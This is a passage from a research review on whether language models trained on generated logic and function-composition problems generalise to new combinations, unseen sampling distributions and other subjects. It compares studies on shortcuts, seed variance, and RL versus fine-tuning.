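Two reviewers objected to synthetic data. The researchers replied that the 185 examples are in natural language, and that the model did well on them after training mostly on generated text. That is a reasonable answer for this test, although the people who wrote the examples had also designed the training data. Other people's wording can be much harder for a model, as the crowdworkers' rephrased sentences were for RuleTaker. The researchers promised to have crowdworkers paraphrase the generated data for the final version, but no such test appears in the main text of the published paper.

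Another reviewer pointed out that the reasoning never went beyond two steps. The researchers agreed that they could extend it, but said they had chosen to study how stated and implicit knowledge combine because the RuleTaker work had already examined longer chains. This leaves open whether models can still combine the skills in longer problems.

The fourth reviewer found it "somewhat misleading" to call this learning, since the model's weights stay the same. The response did not address this, and the published paper still calls the process a form of "one-shot learning", with the quotation marks in the original. The objection is correct, but it concerns whether a correction lasts rather than whether skills combine.

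The most serious unanswered question is the one about repeated runs. Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples, which are determined by a number called the random seed. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, the model used in 2020, with five seeds on each of 13 standard tasks. On a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was only 0.07 percentage points. On COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, accuracy averaged 73.2% with a standard deviation of 12.8 points, and any two runs gave the same answer to only about two thirds of the questions.

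Chance can matter even more when the test differs from the training data, as a test of unseen combinations does by design. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a close relative of RoBERTa, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on cases like "the doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. A single run on new combinations could therefore score unusually high or low, so chance may have affected both the 88% and the drop to 84% after adding class-membership data.

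Tests of composition can avoid most of these problems. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) used 500 test problems at each difficulty level, repeated their central comparisons with several seeds, and chose a task their model could not do at all before training.

### Later use of the data

No later work appears to have repeated the 185-example test on a newer model, although Talmor and colleagues released the examples. Researchers have instead reused the class-membership data. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) used it in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* to check whether editing a model's weights to make it accept one fact ("A viper is a vertebrate") also changes its answer about a consequence ("A viper has a brain"). Foroutan and colleagues translated it into eight other languages to study whether reasoning carries over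 between languages. Neither project tested combinations with counting, sizes or ages.

A high score on the 185 examples would show that a current model can use such statements, but not that it combined separately taught skills, because its original training may well have included the same combinations. A proper repetition of the experiment would have to control what the model learns, include the missing mixture of class membership and counting, run the training several times for each mixture, and use a much larger test.

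In the 2020 experiment, a small language model trained on a mixture of datasets combined its newly learned counting with class membership on most of about 25 hand-written questions. No training example had required both.

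## Does training on generated problems carry over to problems of another kind?

The RuleTaker models and the models in *Leap-Of-Thought* scored nearly perfectly on problems generated by the same programs as their training data. The names in the test problems could be new, but the sentence patterns and the proportions of each kind of problem stayed the same. Users' corrections will not follow those proportions. This doesn't matter if a model has learned the rule of inference, but if it has only learned something that gives right answers on one program's output, it may ignore a correction or misapply it.

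*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites both projects as claiming that networks can learn to reason reliably. The paper tests this claim in a logic so small that every possible problem in it can be defined.

### One logic, two ways of sampling it

Every problem in this logic, SimpleLogic, is about Alice and gives some facts ("Alice is smart", "Alice is cautious"), some rules ("If smart and cautious, sad") and a query, such as whether Alice is sad. As in RuleTaker, a query that does not follow from the facts and rules counts as false. A problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives and at most four times as many rules, and the answer takes no more than six steps. The adjectives are arbitrary labels and the wording never varies, so neither background knowledge nor skill with language helps.

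Zhang and colleagues first set the weights of a 12-layer BERT by hand so that one layer read the problem and each later layer applied every rule whose conditions already held. With these weights, the model solved every problem of up to ten steps, so BERT is large enough for the task. They then tested whether training the same model would produce weights that work as well.

The researchers sampled training problems in two reasonable ways. In the first, which the paper calls Rule-Priority, a program picks facts and rules at random and then works out whether the query is true. In the second, Label-Priority, the program first decides at random which adjectives are true of Alice and then picks facts and rules that agree with this. Both methods can produce every problem in SimpleLogic, and they differ only in how often each problem comes up. The researchers drew 560,000 problems with each method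 and trained a separate BERT model on each set.

| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
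| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Labels first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

A correct procedure would give the right answer whichever way the program had sampled the problem. The trained models were almost perfect on problems sampled the same way as their training problems, but on the other kind they sometimes did little better than a coin toss. Training on both kinds fixed this, but the problem returned when the researchers slightly changed one of the sampling methods.

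### How the number of rules gives away the answer

The models had learned shortcuts, which are features of a problem that correlate with the right answer in the training data but do not determine it. One is the number of rules. Adding a rule can make a query provable but never unprovable, so the query is more likely to be true in problems with more rules. In the rules-first sample, the query was true in 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of problems with 80. A model can therefore do well on problems with many rules by answering "true" without applying the rules.

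To remove this shortcut, developers can discard true examples until half of those left are true. Of the 2,322 problems with 80 rules, only about 170 were false, so a balanced set would keep just 339. Long problems would then almost vanish from the training data. To keep them as common as before, the program has to generate many more problems and throw most of them away. If a share p of the problems with some feature are true, and p is more than half, it must generate

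k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many. For 80 rules, k is about 7. Zhang and colleagues generated ten times as many problems and balanced those with up to 80 rules. A model trained on the balanced set scored 68.1% on six-step problems from the labels-first sample, up from 57.3%. The shortcut had therefore done some of the damage, but removing it left plenty of errors.

Features are harder to remove when they combine. Among problems with 15 facts, 90.8% of queries are true, so k is about 5.5. If the rules also have a certain average length, 97.5% are true and k is 20. If there are also exactly 58 rules, 99.1% are true and k is about 56. k grows roughly exponentially with the number of features, and nobody can list all the features a network might use. The researchers conclude that removing them all is infeasible. This is convincing for their method, which filters random samples, but it doesn't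 rule out designing problems so that a particular shortcut never arises.

Shortcuts are also common in datasets used in practice. In *Certify What You Plant*, Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026) examined ProofWriter, a successor to RuleTaker. In its test set, 96% of the hypotheses that contradict the given statements contain a negation, compared with 7% of those that follow from them. A model that checks only for a negation would score 94.5%. The distractors in *Leap-Of-Thought* block one such shortcut but leave others.

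### Training on proofs instead of answers

A network that outputs only "true" or "false" can use any feature that predicts the answer. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, repeated the BERT experiment and then trained BART, a text-generating model of similar size, on proofs for the same problems. One version wrote the whole proof at once, and the other wrote only the next rule to apply. A conventional program then checked that the rule applied, added its conclusion to the facts, and returned the updated problem to the model.

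| Training and test problems | BERT, answer only | BART, whole proof | BART, one step at a time with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first, tested on rules first | 98.5% | 84.5% | 99.99% |
| Rules first, tested on labels first | 84.7% | 75.2% | 99.99% |
| Labels first, tested on labels first | 98.6% | 93.9% | 99.98% |
| Labels first, tested on rules first | 75.0% | 80.6% | 99.87% |

Despite writing out the proof, the whole-proof model did worse than BERT in three of the four rows, and when trained on the labels-first sample it learned a new shortcut, answering "false" too often on longer problems. Only the step-by-step system almost eliminated the failure, probably because the number of rules helps to predict the final answer but is little help in choosing the next rule. The checker kept track of the facts and rejected inapplicable rules, so the result is for a language model combined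 with a logic program. It rarely rejected a rule, which suggests that the model chose most steps correctly by itself. One of the model's remaining errors was writing "courageous" for "fearless" in a rule.

### Recombining rules and nesting them

SimpleLogic uses the same method of inference in every problem, but a user's correction may contain a rule that the model has never seen and has to apply straight away. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a small network for a task like this. Each training episode had its own miniature language, in which some made-up words stood for colours and others rearranged or repeated them. The network saw 14 examples and then had to translate new phrases with its weights unchanged. Researchers call this meta-learning, because the network practises learning from examples on many small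 tasks. Lake and Baroni presented the network's high accuracy as evidence that a standard network can combine known parts systematically, as people do.

*Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the result, with 95.2% accuracy on new phrases, but found that the test languages were hardly new. Of the 200 languages, 178 used a set of three rule forms that had already occurred together in training, and only one contained a form absent from training.

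The researchers therefore designed harder tests. A rule in these languages has a pattern, which sets the positions of its inputs, and a template for the output. When they combined patterns and templates that had never been paired in training, accuracy was 95.3%, almost the same as the 95.6% for familiar pairs. But when a rule placed its function word before its inputs instead of after the first one, accuracy was 45% for rules with one input and 13% for rules with two. The network could recombine parts it had trained on, but it often failed to apply a rule of a new form, even when the examples demonstrated that rule.

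Nesting, in which one rule works on the output of another, caused an even clearer failure. Suppose that f swaps whatever stands on either side of it, that g leaves the order alone, and that a, b, c and d each stand for a colour. In one of the test languages, the phrase "a f b g c f d" works out as follows:

1. g joins b and c, which gives b c.
2. The first f swaps a with b c, which gives b c a.
3. The second f swaps b c a with d, which gives d b c a.

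The network got the inner part, "a f b g c", right every time. Given the correct result of that part, as in "b c a f d", it got the last step right 98.8% of the time. But it scored 0% on whole phrases of this form, which use f, then g, then f. It scored 100% on phrases of the same length that used f three times, so length was not the cause. About 80% of its answers to the mixed phrase were d c b a, the correct answer to the phrase with three f's, as if g had been another f. For the reverse arrangement, g f g, it got both parts right every time and the whole phrase right 2.6% of the time.

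This is strong evidence that a model can handle both parts of a problem and still fail on the whole problem. But the evidence comes from small networks that must answer in one go, and about three quarters of their training phrases used at most one function. The networks also did much better on some other mixed phrases, with up to 98.8% accuracy. Willkomm and colleagues trained each network only once, though the networks that Lake and Baroni released failed in the same way.

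### From generated puzzles to mathematics

Developers of larger models also use generated problems. Ordinary text may teach the underlying inferences poorly. In *Does Pre-training Induce Systematic Inference?*, Porada, Sordoni and Cheung (2021) inserted statements like "birds can fly" into BERT's original training text. Late in training, this raised the probability of the matching conclusion, such as "robins can fly", no more than it raised the probability of an unrelated control statement. After fine-tuning on the *Leap-Of-Thought* data, the same model scored 89% on the version that leaves out the linking fact. The ability therefore seems to come from the generated examples, although having the statement in its input also gave the fine-tuned model an advantage.

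Recent projects train models with RL on generated problems and then test them on other subjects. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 100 problem generators, from algebra to games. *SynLogic* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses 35 types of puzzle, including Sudoku. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses only generated logic problems but varies how many steps the problems take and which logical words they contain.

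| Study | Model and training | Clear gains | Small gains, none, or a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, logic with "if", "and", "or", "not" and "for all" | Average of eight maths and science benchmarks, 49.4% to 60.1% | With simpler logics ("if" alone, or "if" and "and"), the average levels off near 52% |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, logic tasks | Pattern tasks, 11.6% to 24.9%; graph problems, 19.8% to 28.9% | Games, 8.4% to 7.6% |
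| Stojanovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, generated maths | MATH, 48.5% to 58.2% | GSM8K, 76.2% to 76.7% |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, generated maths | None | MATH, 45.1% to 46.2%; GSM8K, 77.1% to 77.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, puzzles | AIME 2024, 0.3% to 10.0%; MATH 500, 64.6% to 71.8% | Maker's own instruction-tuned version scores higher on MATH 500 (76.4%) |
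| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, puzzles | AIME 2024, 4.5% to 19.6%; MATH 500, 68.6% to 82.0% | Instruction-tuned version scores about the same on MATH 500 (82.2%) |

(GSM8K contains school word problems, MATH and MATH 500 contain harder competition problems, and AIME is a difficult competition for school students.)

The size of the gain depends on which model is used for comparison. Liu and colleagues began with models that had only learned to predict text. Such models often lose marks because they don't answer in the required form, and almost any RL would improve that. A fairer comparison is with the instruction-tuned versions, which the maker had already trained to follow requests. Puzzle training gave no advantage over those on MATH 500, though the larger puzzle-trained model scored 19.6% on AIME, against 10.0% for its instruction-tuned counterpart. *ReSyn* (2026) reports a more consistent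 gain. Qwen2.5-7B trained on automatically generated tasks beat the instruction-tuned version on all four reasoning and maths benchmarks.

The logic experiments by Wang and colleagues are the best evidence that something more general carries over. RL with rewards unrelated to correctness did not reproduce the gains, so they do not come merely from practice at producing answers. Fine-tuning did not reproduce them either. A model also can't solve the problems by counting rules, because the four candidate conclusions in each problem share the same input. The program breaks the proofs of three of them by removing or altering one statement.

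Even with a similar number of steps, training on richer logic helped more: the gain was 0.5 points with "if" alone and 8.1 points with the full set of logical words. It is less clear what carried over to mathematics. The models may have learned to work through problems at greater length, which would help in most subjects even if no specific rule of logic carried over.

Training on puzzles can also make a model worse at other things. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on a single set of puzzles often lowered coding scores, while combining two sets made the drop smaller. Performance on some tasks outside puzzles rose at first and then fell, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to fixed formats. Results can depend on how many attempts a model gets. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-weight model trained only on puzzles improved on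 hard mathematics, but it counts a problem as solved if any of several attempts is right, so a user who reads only one answer would see less of that benefit.

A model can also carry over a wrong assumption. Juran and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on a mixture that included problems listing every fact about an imagined world. On FOLIO, a benchmark whose problems do not list everything, the models then began to treat statements as false when the problem did not settle them. Hiding some of the facts in the training problems corrected this. With every mixture the researchers tried, however, the models still accepted a conclusion after a statement it depended on had been removed. Such a model might agree that a whale has a belly button whether or not the user had supplied the rule about mammals. A test of corrections should therefore also check the model's answer without the correction.

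### Which changes a model survives

Changing the names in a problem does little harm when the model was trained on arbitrary names. The logic problems that transferred to mathematics used made-up words, and the miniature languages gave words new meanings in every episode. Without such training, new names can do a great deal of harm. Mystery Blocksworld changes all the names in Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about stacking blocks, and Juran and colleagues confirmed that the two have identical structure. They cite tests of models that came before OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model from 2024, in which scores fell from as much as 62.6% on the original puzzles to under 5% on the renamed ones.

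A change in how problems are sampled is a greater danger, at least for models that output only an answer. It can also mislead researchers about what a model has learned. In an early comparison by Juran and colleagues, training a small Qwen3 model on problems that really required many steps seemed to raise accuracy on one outside test by 11 points. Most of the gain came from a link between long proofs and negated hypotheses. After balancing the negations, they found no reliable difference on any test. No study covered here repeats the SimpleLogic experiment on a large current model that writes out its reasoning, so we don't know how much a change in sampling would hurt such a model.

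When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on logic problems with a depth of up to 12 or 14 steps, it could also solve somewhat deeper ones, but its accuracy fell to about the level of guessing at three times the training depth. Training on deeper problems extends this range but requires more training. The number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy grew in proportion to D^γ, where D is the depth of the problems and γ was 1.05 for logic with only "if" and 2.60 for the richest logic. Doubling the depth therefore takes about twice as much training in the first case and six times as much in the second.

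Some larger models can already solve problems that need much longer proofs without this training. On problems by Juran and colleagues in which every proof needs at least 13 steps, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 100% and Gemma-4-31B scored 95%, but gpt-oss-120b scored only 10%.

The evidence on natural wording is encouraging but less precise. RuleTaker models did much worse on rephrased sentences. But in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026), RL on template-written questions about fictional people and places improved performance on real questions that require several facts. The training and test questions had no facts in common, so the models must have learned something about combining facts. This result is the closest to what users need, although the researchers say the extent of the transfer is still an open question.

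Small differences in wording still cause errors. In one widely used dataset, general rules begin with "something that", which models often interpret as one particular thing. When Juran and colleagues changed this to "everything that", gpt-oss-120b's accuracy rose from 59% to 66% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 58% to 63%, though both gains are close to what chance could produce.

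## Will a model that learned skills one at a time combine them?

The 2020 test couldn't settle this, partly because RoBERTa may have encountered some of the combined skills in its original training. A cleaner test needs skills the model cannot have encountered before. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) made such skills out of 25 small functions that each transform a string of characters. For example, one removes the vowels and another sorts the letters. Each has a meaningless name, such as func_16, so a model cannot guess from the name what the function does.

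### Practising on pairs of functions

Yuan and colleagues first taught the functions separately to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights. They showed it a function's code and a string, had it work out the result in writing, and kept the correct answers. They then removed the code from the questions and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these answers, so that it had to learn what each function's name stood for. Training a model on its own correct answers in this way is called rejection fine-tuning.

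Problems that combine functions put one inside another. Suppose that f collapses repeated neighbouring letters into one, and g adds a reversed copy of the string to its end. For the string "tiheass", g(f(x)) works out as follows:

1. f turns "tiheass" into "tiheas".
2. g turns "tiheas" into "tiheassaehit".

Applying the functions in the opposite order gives "tiheasaehit", which is one letter shorter. The model therefore has to apply both functions in the right order and has almost no chance of guessing the answer.

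The second stage of training used reinforcement learning (RL). The functions' code was hidden, and the model was rewarded only for a correct final string. One copy of the model practised single functions and another practised pairs. The researchers kept half of the functions out of this stage and used them for the test. The test had 256 problems at each depth of nesting. Both copies had already learned every test function alone, but neither had practised putting one inside another.

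After RL on single functions, the model got about 90% of single-function problems right, but fewer than 25% of pairs and almost none of the problems with three or more functions. After RL on pairs, it got 64% of pairs right, about 30% of problems with three functions and 15% of those with four.

Yuan and colleagues had another language model sort the answers to three-function problems by type of error. Without RL on pairs, more than half of the answers ignored the nesting, which in the example above would mean stopping at "tiheas". More than a third misread the order or structure of the functions. After RL on pairs, no answer ignored the nesting, and 28% were correct. Another 55% followed the nesting but got one of the functions wrong.

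The researchers conclude that RL taught the model a new skill. On five-function problems, the advantage of the model trained with pairs over the untrained model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with a thousand. If RL only made a model more likely to give answers it could already produce, as others have argued, the gap should have closed with more attempts. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found much the same in a symbol-rewriting task for which they controlled all of the model's earlier training. After RL, the model solved problems that the earlier model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

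The model may still have learned something quite simple. Llama had surely seen nested functions in ordinary program code. Fine-tuning on 116,000 single-function answers may have given it a habit of handling one function and stopping, and RL on pairs may have broken that habit. The practical result for a developer is the same, because teaching skills separately would then create the problem that the later training has to solve.

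### Does it have to be reinforcement learning?

Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning on the pair problems, repeating it as the model improved. The model scored only 15% on pairs and never more than 2.6% on deeper problems. In the rewriting task of Abdulsalam and colleagues, rejection fine-tuning also helped at first, but the gains then levelled off.

Predicting the next word can still teach composition. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) describes small networks trained from scratch on 30–100 different chains of five functions, with each step written out. They then handled 3,125 unseen chains almost perfectly without any RL. Like Llama, networks trained only on the separate functions failed to combine them. But the two projects' results differ on how well a model can learn from combined examples without RL. The variety of the chains may help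 explain the difference, and so may the small networks having no earlier habits to unlearn.

### What the string scores leave out

Some of the string problems that pair two functions can be solved by applying only one. For example, reversing the order of the words does nothing to a one-word string, so a model that ignores this function can still get the pair right. Part of the score on pairs for the model trained on single functions may therefore have come from problems that didn't require combining anything. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the same task but drops the functions that duplicate another function or leave most inputs unchanged, which reduces the library to 21 functions.

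Strings are also hard for language models, which read text in chunks rather than letter by letter. *Debugging code world models* (2026) tested a model trained to predict what programs do, using 15 of the string functions it handled well one at a time. Its accuracy was 75% on pairs of these functions and 25% on chains of five. On chains of five functions that worked on numbers, lists and other kinds of data, its accuracy was 100%. So Llama's low scores on deep string problems are partly due to the strings themselves, and probably understate how well it had learned to combine functions.

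Yuan and colleagues' second task was Countdown, the number puzzle that Park and colleagues also used, which doesn't involve strings. Yuan's team taught a model basic Countdown alongside the string functions, then gave it RL on strings only.

| Training | Accuracy on three-number Countdown puzzles |
|---|---|
| Basic Countdown and string functions, no RL | about 17% |
| The same, then RL on single string functions | about 20% |
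| The same, then RL on single string functions and pairs | about 35% |
| String functions only, then RL on single functions and pairs | failed completely |

Practice at combining string functions therefore helped with a different subject, but only if the model already had the basic skill in that subject. The benefit shrank quickly, with accuracy at about 6% on four-number puzzles. The model may have learned to keep going until it has dealt with every part of a problem, which would help with both tasks.

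### Training on operations or on whole sequences

He and colleagues compared the same two kinds of practice on data structures, ways of organising data in a program, such as lists and search trees. Of the three levels of difficulty, their insertion and deletion problems cover the first, where the model repeats one operation, and the second, where it switches between two. At the third level, the problem splits into branches whose results the model has to merge.

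Suppose the model has to find the largest total of any unbroken run of numbers in the list 2, −1, 3. It splits the list into (2, −1) and (3). The best run on the left totals 2 and the best on the right totals 3, but the best run in the whole list crosses the split, uses all three numbers and totals 4. To find it, the model also has to record the best run that ends at the split, which totals 2 − 1 = 1, and the best run that starts there, which totals 3. In the actual task, the list is longer, and the model has to repeat this at every split and give the complete tree of results.

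The main model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, was trained on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested on lengths up to 30. On the branching task, it was nearly perfect at the separate skills, such as splitting a list or merging two given results. RL on those skills barely improved its accuracy on whole trees, and that accuracy soon fell to almost zero as the lists grew. RL on whole trees worked much better, although accuracy still dropped sharply with length. On sequences that mixed insertions with deletions, He and colleagues found the same pattern in two other models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

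Practice on sequences also improved single operations, but the transfer didn't go the other way. The comparison somewhat favours sequences, because both kinds of training ran for 30 steps with the same number of problems per step, and a sequence of ten operations contains ten times as much practice as a single operation. This difference in practice can't be the main reason for the failure on whole trees, because the model hardly needed more practice at the separate skills.

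He and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on written solutions that a program had generated from templates. The model did well on sequences of the lengths it had trained on, but much worse on longer ones, where RL held up better. RL also had an advantage in the string experiments.

Models trained on sequences did only modestly better than the untrained one when the problems were rewritten as stories. One test turned a search tree into a story about patients phoning to book appointments, and another turned a graph into a network of tunnels between planets. Changing the shape of the trees or the density of the graphs hurt performance less, and the trained model stayed ahead of the untrained one throughout. Users' corrections, like the stories, are in ordinary language, so a model that combines skills well in a formal exercise may not do so when a user needs it to.

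A small pilot used a more practical task, turning a request into calls to Python functions. Training on 300 requests that needed one call did not transfer well to requests that needed several, while training on 300 requests that needed several helped with both kinds. But some requests, such as one for the weather in several cities, need several calls that do not use each other's results. The model may have learned only to write more than one call, which is a much weaker form of composition than the sequences require.

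### Why good single steps can make a bad sequence

He and colleagues give two reasons why practice on single operations transfers so poorly. The simpler one is that errors compound. If a model's errors are independent and its accuracy on each step is p, it gets all T steps right with probability p^T. At 95% per step, that is about 60% for ten steps and 21% for thirty. To solve 90% of ten-step problems, the model would need about 99% accuracy on each step. That same increase from 95% to 99% would raise its success rate on thirty-step problems from 21% to 74%, so a small difference on a test of single operations can become a large one over many steps.

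Compounding errors are enough to explain some failures, without supposing that the model is unable to compose the steps. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), large models had to repeatedly multiply a number and add to it. Their accuracy fell with the number of steps as one would expect if small random errors were accumulating.

Compounding errors cannot explain the string results, however. A model that gets 90% of single functions right should get about 81% of pairs and 73% of triples right. After RL on single functions, Llama got less than 25% of pairs and almost no triples right.

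The other reason is that a sequence of operations can produce intermediate states that never appeared in the model's practice. Suppose the model has to insert 5, 2 and 8 into a search tree, delete 2, and then insert 3. The last insertion applies to the tree that the deletion left. Practice on single insertions covers this step only if it included a tree like that one.

He and colleagues construct an extreme case in which a model has to insert the numbers 1 to 10 into an empty list, one after another. It can do every insertion except the last, when the list already holds 1 to 9. The model scores 90% when tested on the ten insertions separately, but zero when tested on the whole sequence, because every attempt ends with the step it cannot do. If it instead had an independent 90% chance of getting each insertion right, it would score 35% on the whole sequence.

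They combine the two causes in one inequality:

probability of failing a sequence ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the model's error rate on single operations, averaged over the states it practised on. C measures how badly the practice matches the sequences. It is the largest ratio, over all states, of the average number of times a state occurs in a correct sequence to that state's share of the practice problems. If the practice matches the sequences perfectly, C equals the number of steps. A 5% error rate then allows up to 50% failure over ten steps, compared with the 40% that independent errors would give. But if every sequence passes once through a state that makes up 1% of the practice, C is at least 100, and a model with 99% accuracy on single operations could fail every time.

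When a problem has two branches waiting, the model also has to decide which to work on next. It cannot learn to do this by practicing single operations, because a problem with only one operation never involves that choice.

The inequality limits how often a model can fail, so it shows that failure is possible but not that these two causes produced it. It also assumes that a model performs a step equally well alone and inside a longer problem, which He and colleagues acknowledge makes the guarantee optimistic. The string experiments suggest that this assumption is too generous, because Llama knew the functions but often left one out when they were nested. That error is neither a mistake in a single step nor the result of an unfamiliar string.

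Transfer from sequences to single operations is easier to explain. The first step of a sequence is a single operation, and a mistake there usually ruins the final answer. A model that gets 90% of sequences right must therefore get at least about 90% of first steps right.

### Does training have to cover every junction?

Developers can't include every possible sequence in training, so they need to know how many are enough. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, using 24 of the string functions. They also varied which earlier results each step used. For example, a third step might use only the result of the first, or the results of both the first and the second.

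They fine-tuned a model on three-step chains, then trained it further from that checkpoint using RL on either single skills or three-step chains. They tested the resulting models on four-step problems whose combinations appeared in neither stage.

| Training | Accuracy on unseen four-step problems |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on three-step chains | 4.8% |
| The same, then RL on single skills | 14.8% |
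| The same, then RL on three-step chains | 42.6% |

Practice on single skills helped this model, but it barely helped Llama on long chains. This model had already seen chains during fine-tuning, so getting better at individual steps may have been enough for it to complete some chains. Practice on chains still helped almost four times as much as practice on single skills. It also improved the model's accuracy on single functions by 43.7 points over fine-tuning alone, although neither stage of that training included single-function problems. This is the same one-way transfer that He and colleagues found.

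Kong and colleagues prove that a model that has learned the separate parts can combine them into a new chain if the parts that meet at each junction also met and fitted together somewhere in training. Suppose a new problem removes the vowels from a string, sorts the letters, mirrors the result and then doubles every letter. Training could have shown vowel removal then sorting in one chain, sorting then mirroring in another, and mirroring then doubling in a third. If no training chain had sorting then mirroring, the theorem gives no guarantee.

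This would save a lot of training data. Twenty-four functions form 576 ordered pairs, including each function followed by itself, but 331,776 chains of four. The saving is smaller if each junction also depends on which earlier results a step uses.

The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. Yuan and colleagues kept the test functions out of RL, so their model had never practised combining them, yet it got 64% of the pairs right. It had apparently learned a general procedure for passing the result of an inner function to an outer one.

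Other experiments by Kong and colleagues show that such a procedure has limits. When they removed eight of the 24 functions from RL, the model's accuracy dropped on chains that used them. When they put the functions back as single-function problems, the model still did poorly on longer chains. Putting back chains that contained the functions recovered much of the lost accuracy. The same was true when they removed and restored one of the patterns for passing results between steps. These results are less encouraging than the 64%, but they are compatible with it, because the model of Yuan and colleagues might have scored even higher on functions it had practised in pairs.

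The functions covered in the earlier fine-tuning also matter. In one comparison, Kong and colleagues left four functions out of fine-tuning but included all of them in RL. After RL, accuracy on three-step chains seen in training was 96%, compared with 98% when fine-tuning had covered every function. On unseen three-step chains, it was 36% instead of 55%. A developer who tested only familiar chains would hardly notice the damage. The models generalised best when fine-tuning covered all the functions and RL then used different chains from those in fine-tuning.

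### Mathematics, where one skill has to change another

A string function works the same way wherever its input comes from, whereas a mathematics problem may require the model to adapt one skill to another. The combined problems in *OMEGA*, by Sun and colleagues, are of this kind. For example, a model practises reasoning about polygons and, separately, counting nested patterns. In the test, it must count nested figures inside a polygon.

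Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each of several pairs of skills. The model often scored above 69% on the separate skills, but little of this carried over to problems that combined them, except in a few cases where the two skills were closely related. A second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, showed the same pattern.

Yuan and colleagues point out that this training contained no combined problems, so nothing rewarded the model for combining skills. On that reading, *OMEGA* agrees with their results for single functions. It remains unclear whether RL on some combined problems would help with others, as RL on pairs of string functions did. It may help less here, because a general habit of passing a result from one step to the next would not enable a model to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

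Practicing each skill separately was enough for the bouncing-ball programs described earlier, probably because the model could simply merge pieces of code. So whether separately taught skills combine depends partly on how hard they are to join.

### When reinforcement learning on combinations fails

The string results conflict more directly with *Select and Improve*, in which RL on algebra chains of three to five parts failed unless the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. The researchers acknowledge this conflict.

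The length of the practice problems is one likely reason. RL can reinforce a good answer only if the model sometimes produces one. Yuan and colleagues trained their model on pairs, some of which it could already solve, and gave it 16 attempts at each problem. If a model solves a pair 10% of the time, it has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it solves a five-part chain 0.1% of the time, it has less than a 1% chance of a success in eight attempts, the number used in *Select and Improve*. A few two-part examples in fine-tuning could raise the success rate enough for RL to start working. In Kong and colleagues' theory, too, RL strengthens a useful step only if the current model already takes it some of the time.

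The projects differ in other ways. *Select and Improve* used a model with 1.5 billion weights instead of 8 billion, and about 1,000 RL problems instead of 50,000. Its training adjusted only a small set of added weights and included a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, which Yuan and colleagues set to zero. Any of these could make it harder for a model to learn a new way of answering. To find out which ones matter, someone would have to train the same model on pairs and on longer chains with everything else equal.

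Another experiment in *Select and Improve* shows how strongly the earlier fine-tuning can limit RL. Some problems gave a starting value and asked for the result of several operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting value. Fine-tuning taught the model to work through the operations forwards, backwards, or both. When the model had learned only one method, RL on longer problems did not lead it to discover the other, and accuracy levelled off at about 60% if that method was forwards and 50% if it was backwards. When the model knew both methods, it learned during RL which to use for each kind of problem, and accuracy rose to at least 95%.

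The Countdown experiments of Park and colleagues are consistent with this. Their base model occasionally wrote the patterns that were missing from its training, so RL could strengthen them. The models learned shallow, balanced expressions such as (A + B) × (C − D) before deep, lopsided ones. They remained unreliable when the complicated part was on the right, as in A − (B × (C + D)). A model writes from left to right, so here it may have to choose A before it has worked out the rest.

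The choice is less stark with larger models and more ordinary problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes a method that joins two existing problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. Models that practised on these joined problems became better at solving three linked problems, as the lower rows of this table show.

| Test | RL on single skills or problems | RL on combinations |
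|---|---|---|
| Three nested string functions (Yuan and colleagues) | near 0% | about 30% |
| Unseen four-step string problems (Kong and colleagues) | 14.8% | 42.6% |
| Three linked problems, 4-billion-weight model (*Composition-RL*) | 40.3% | 69.4% |
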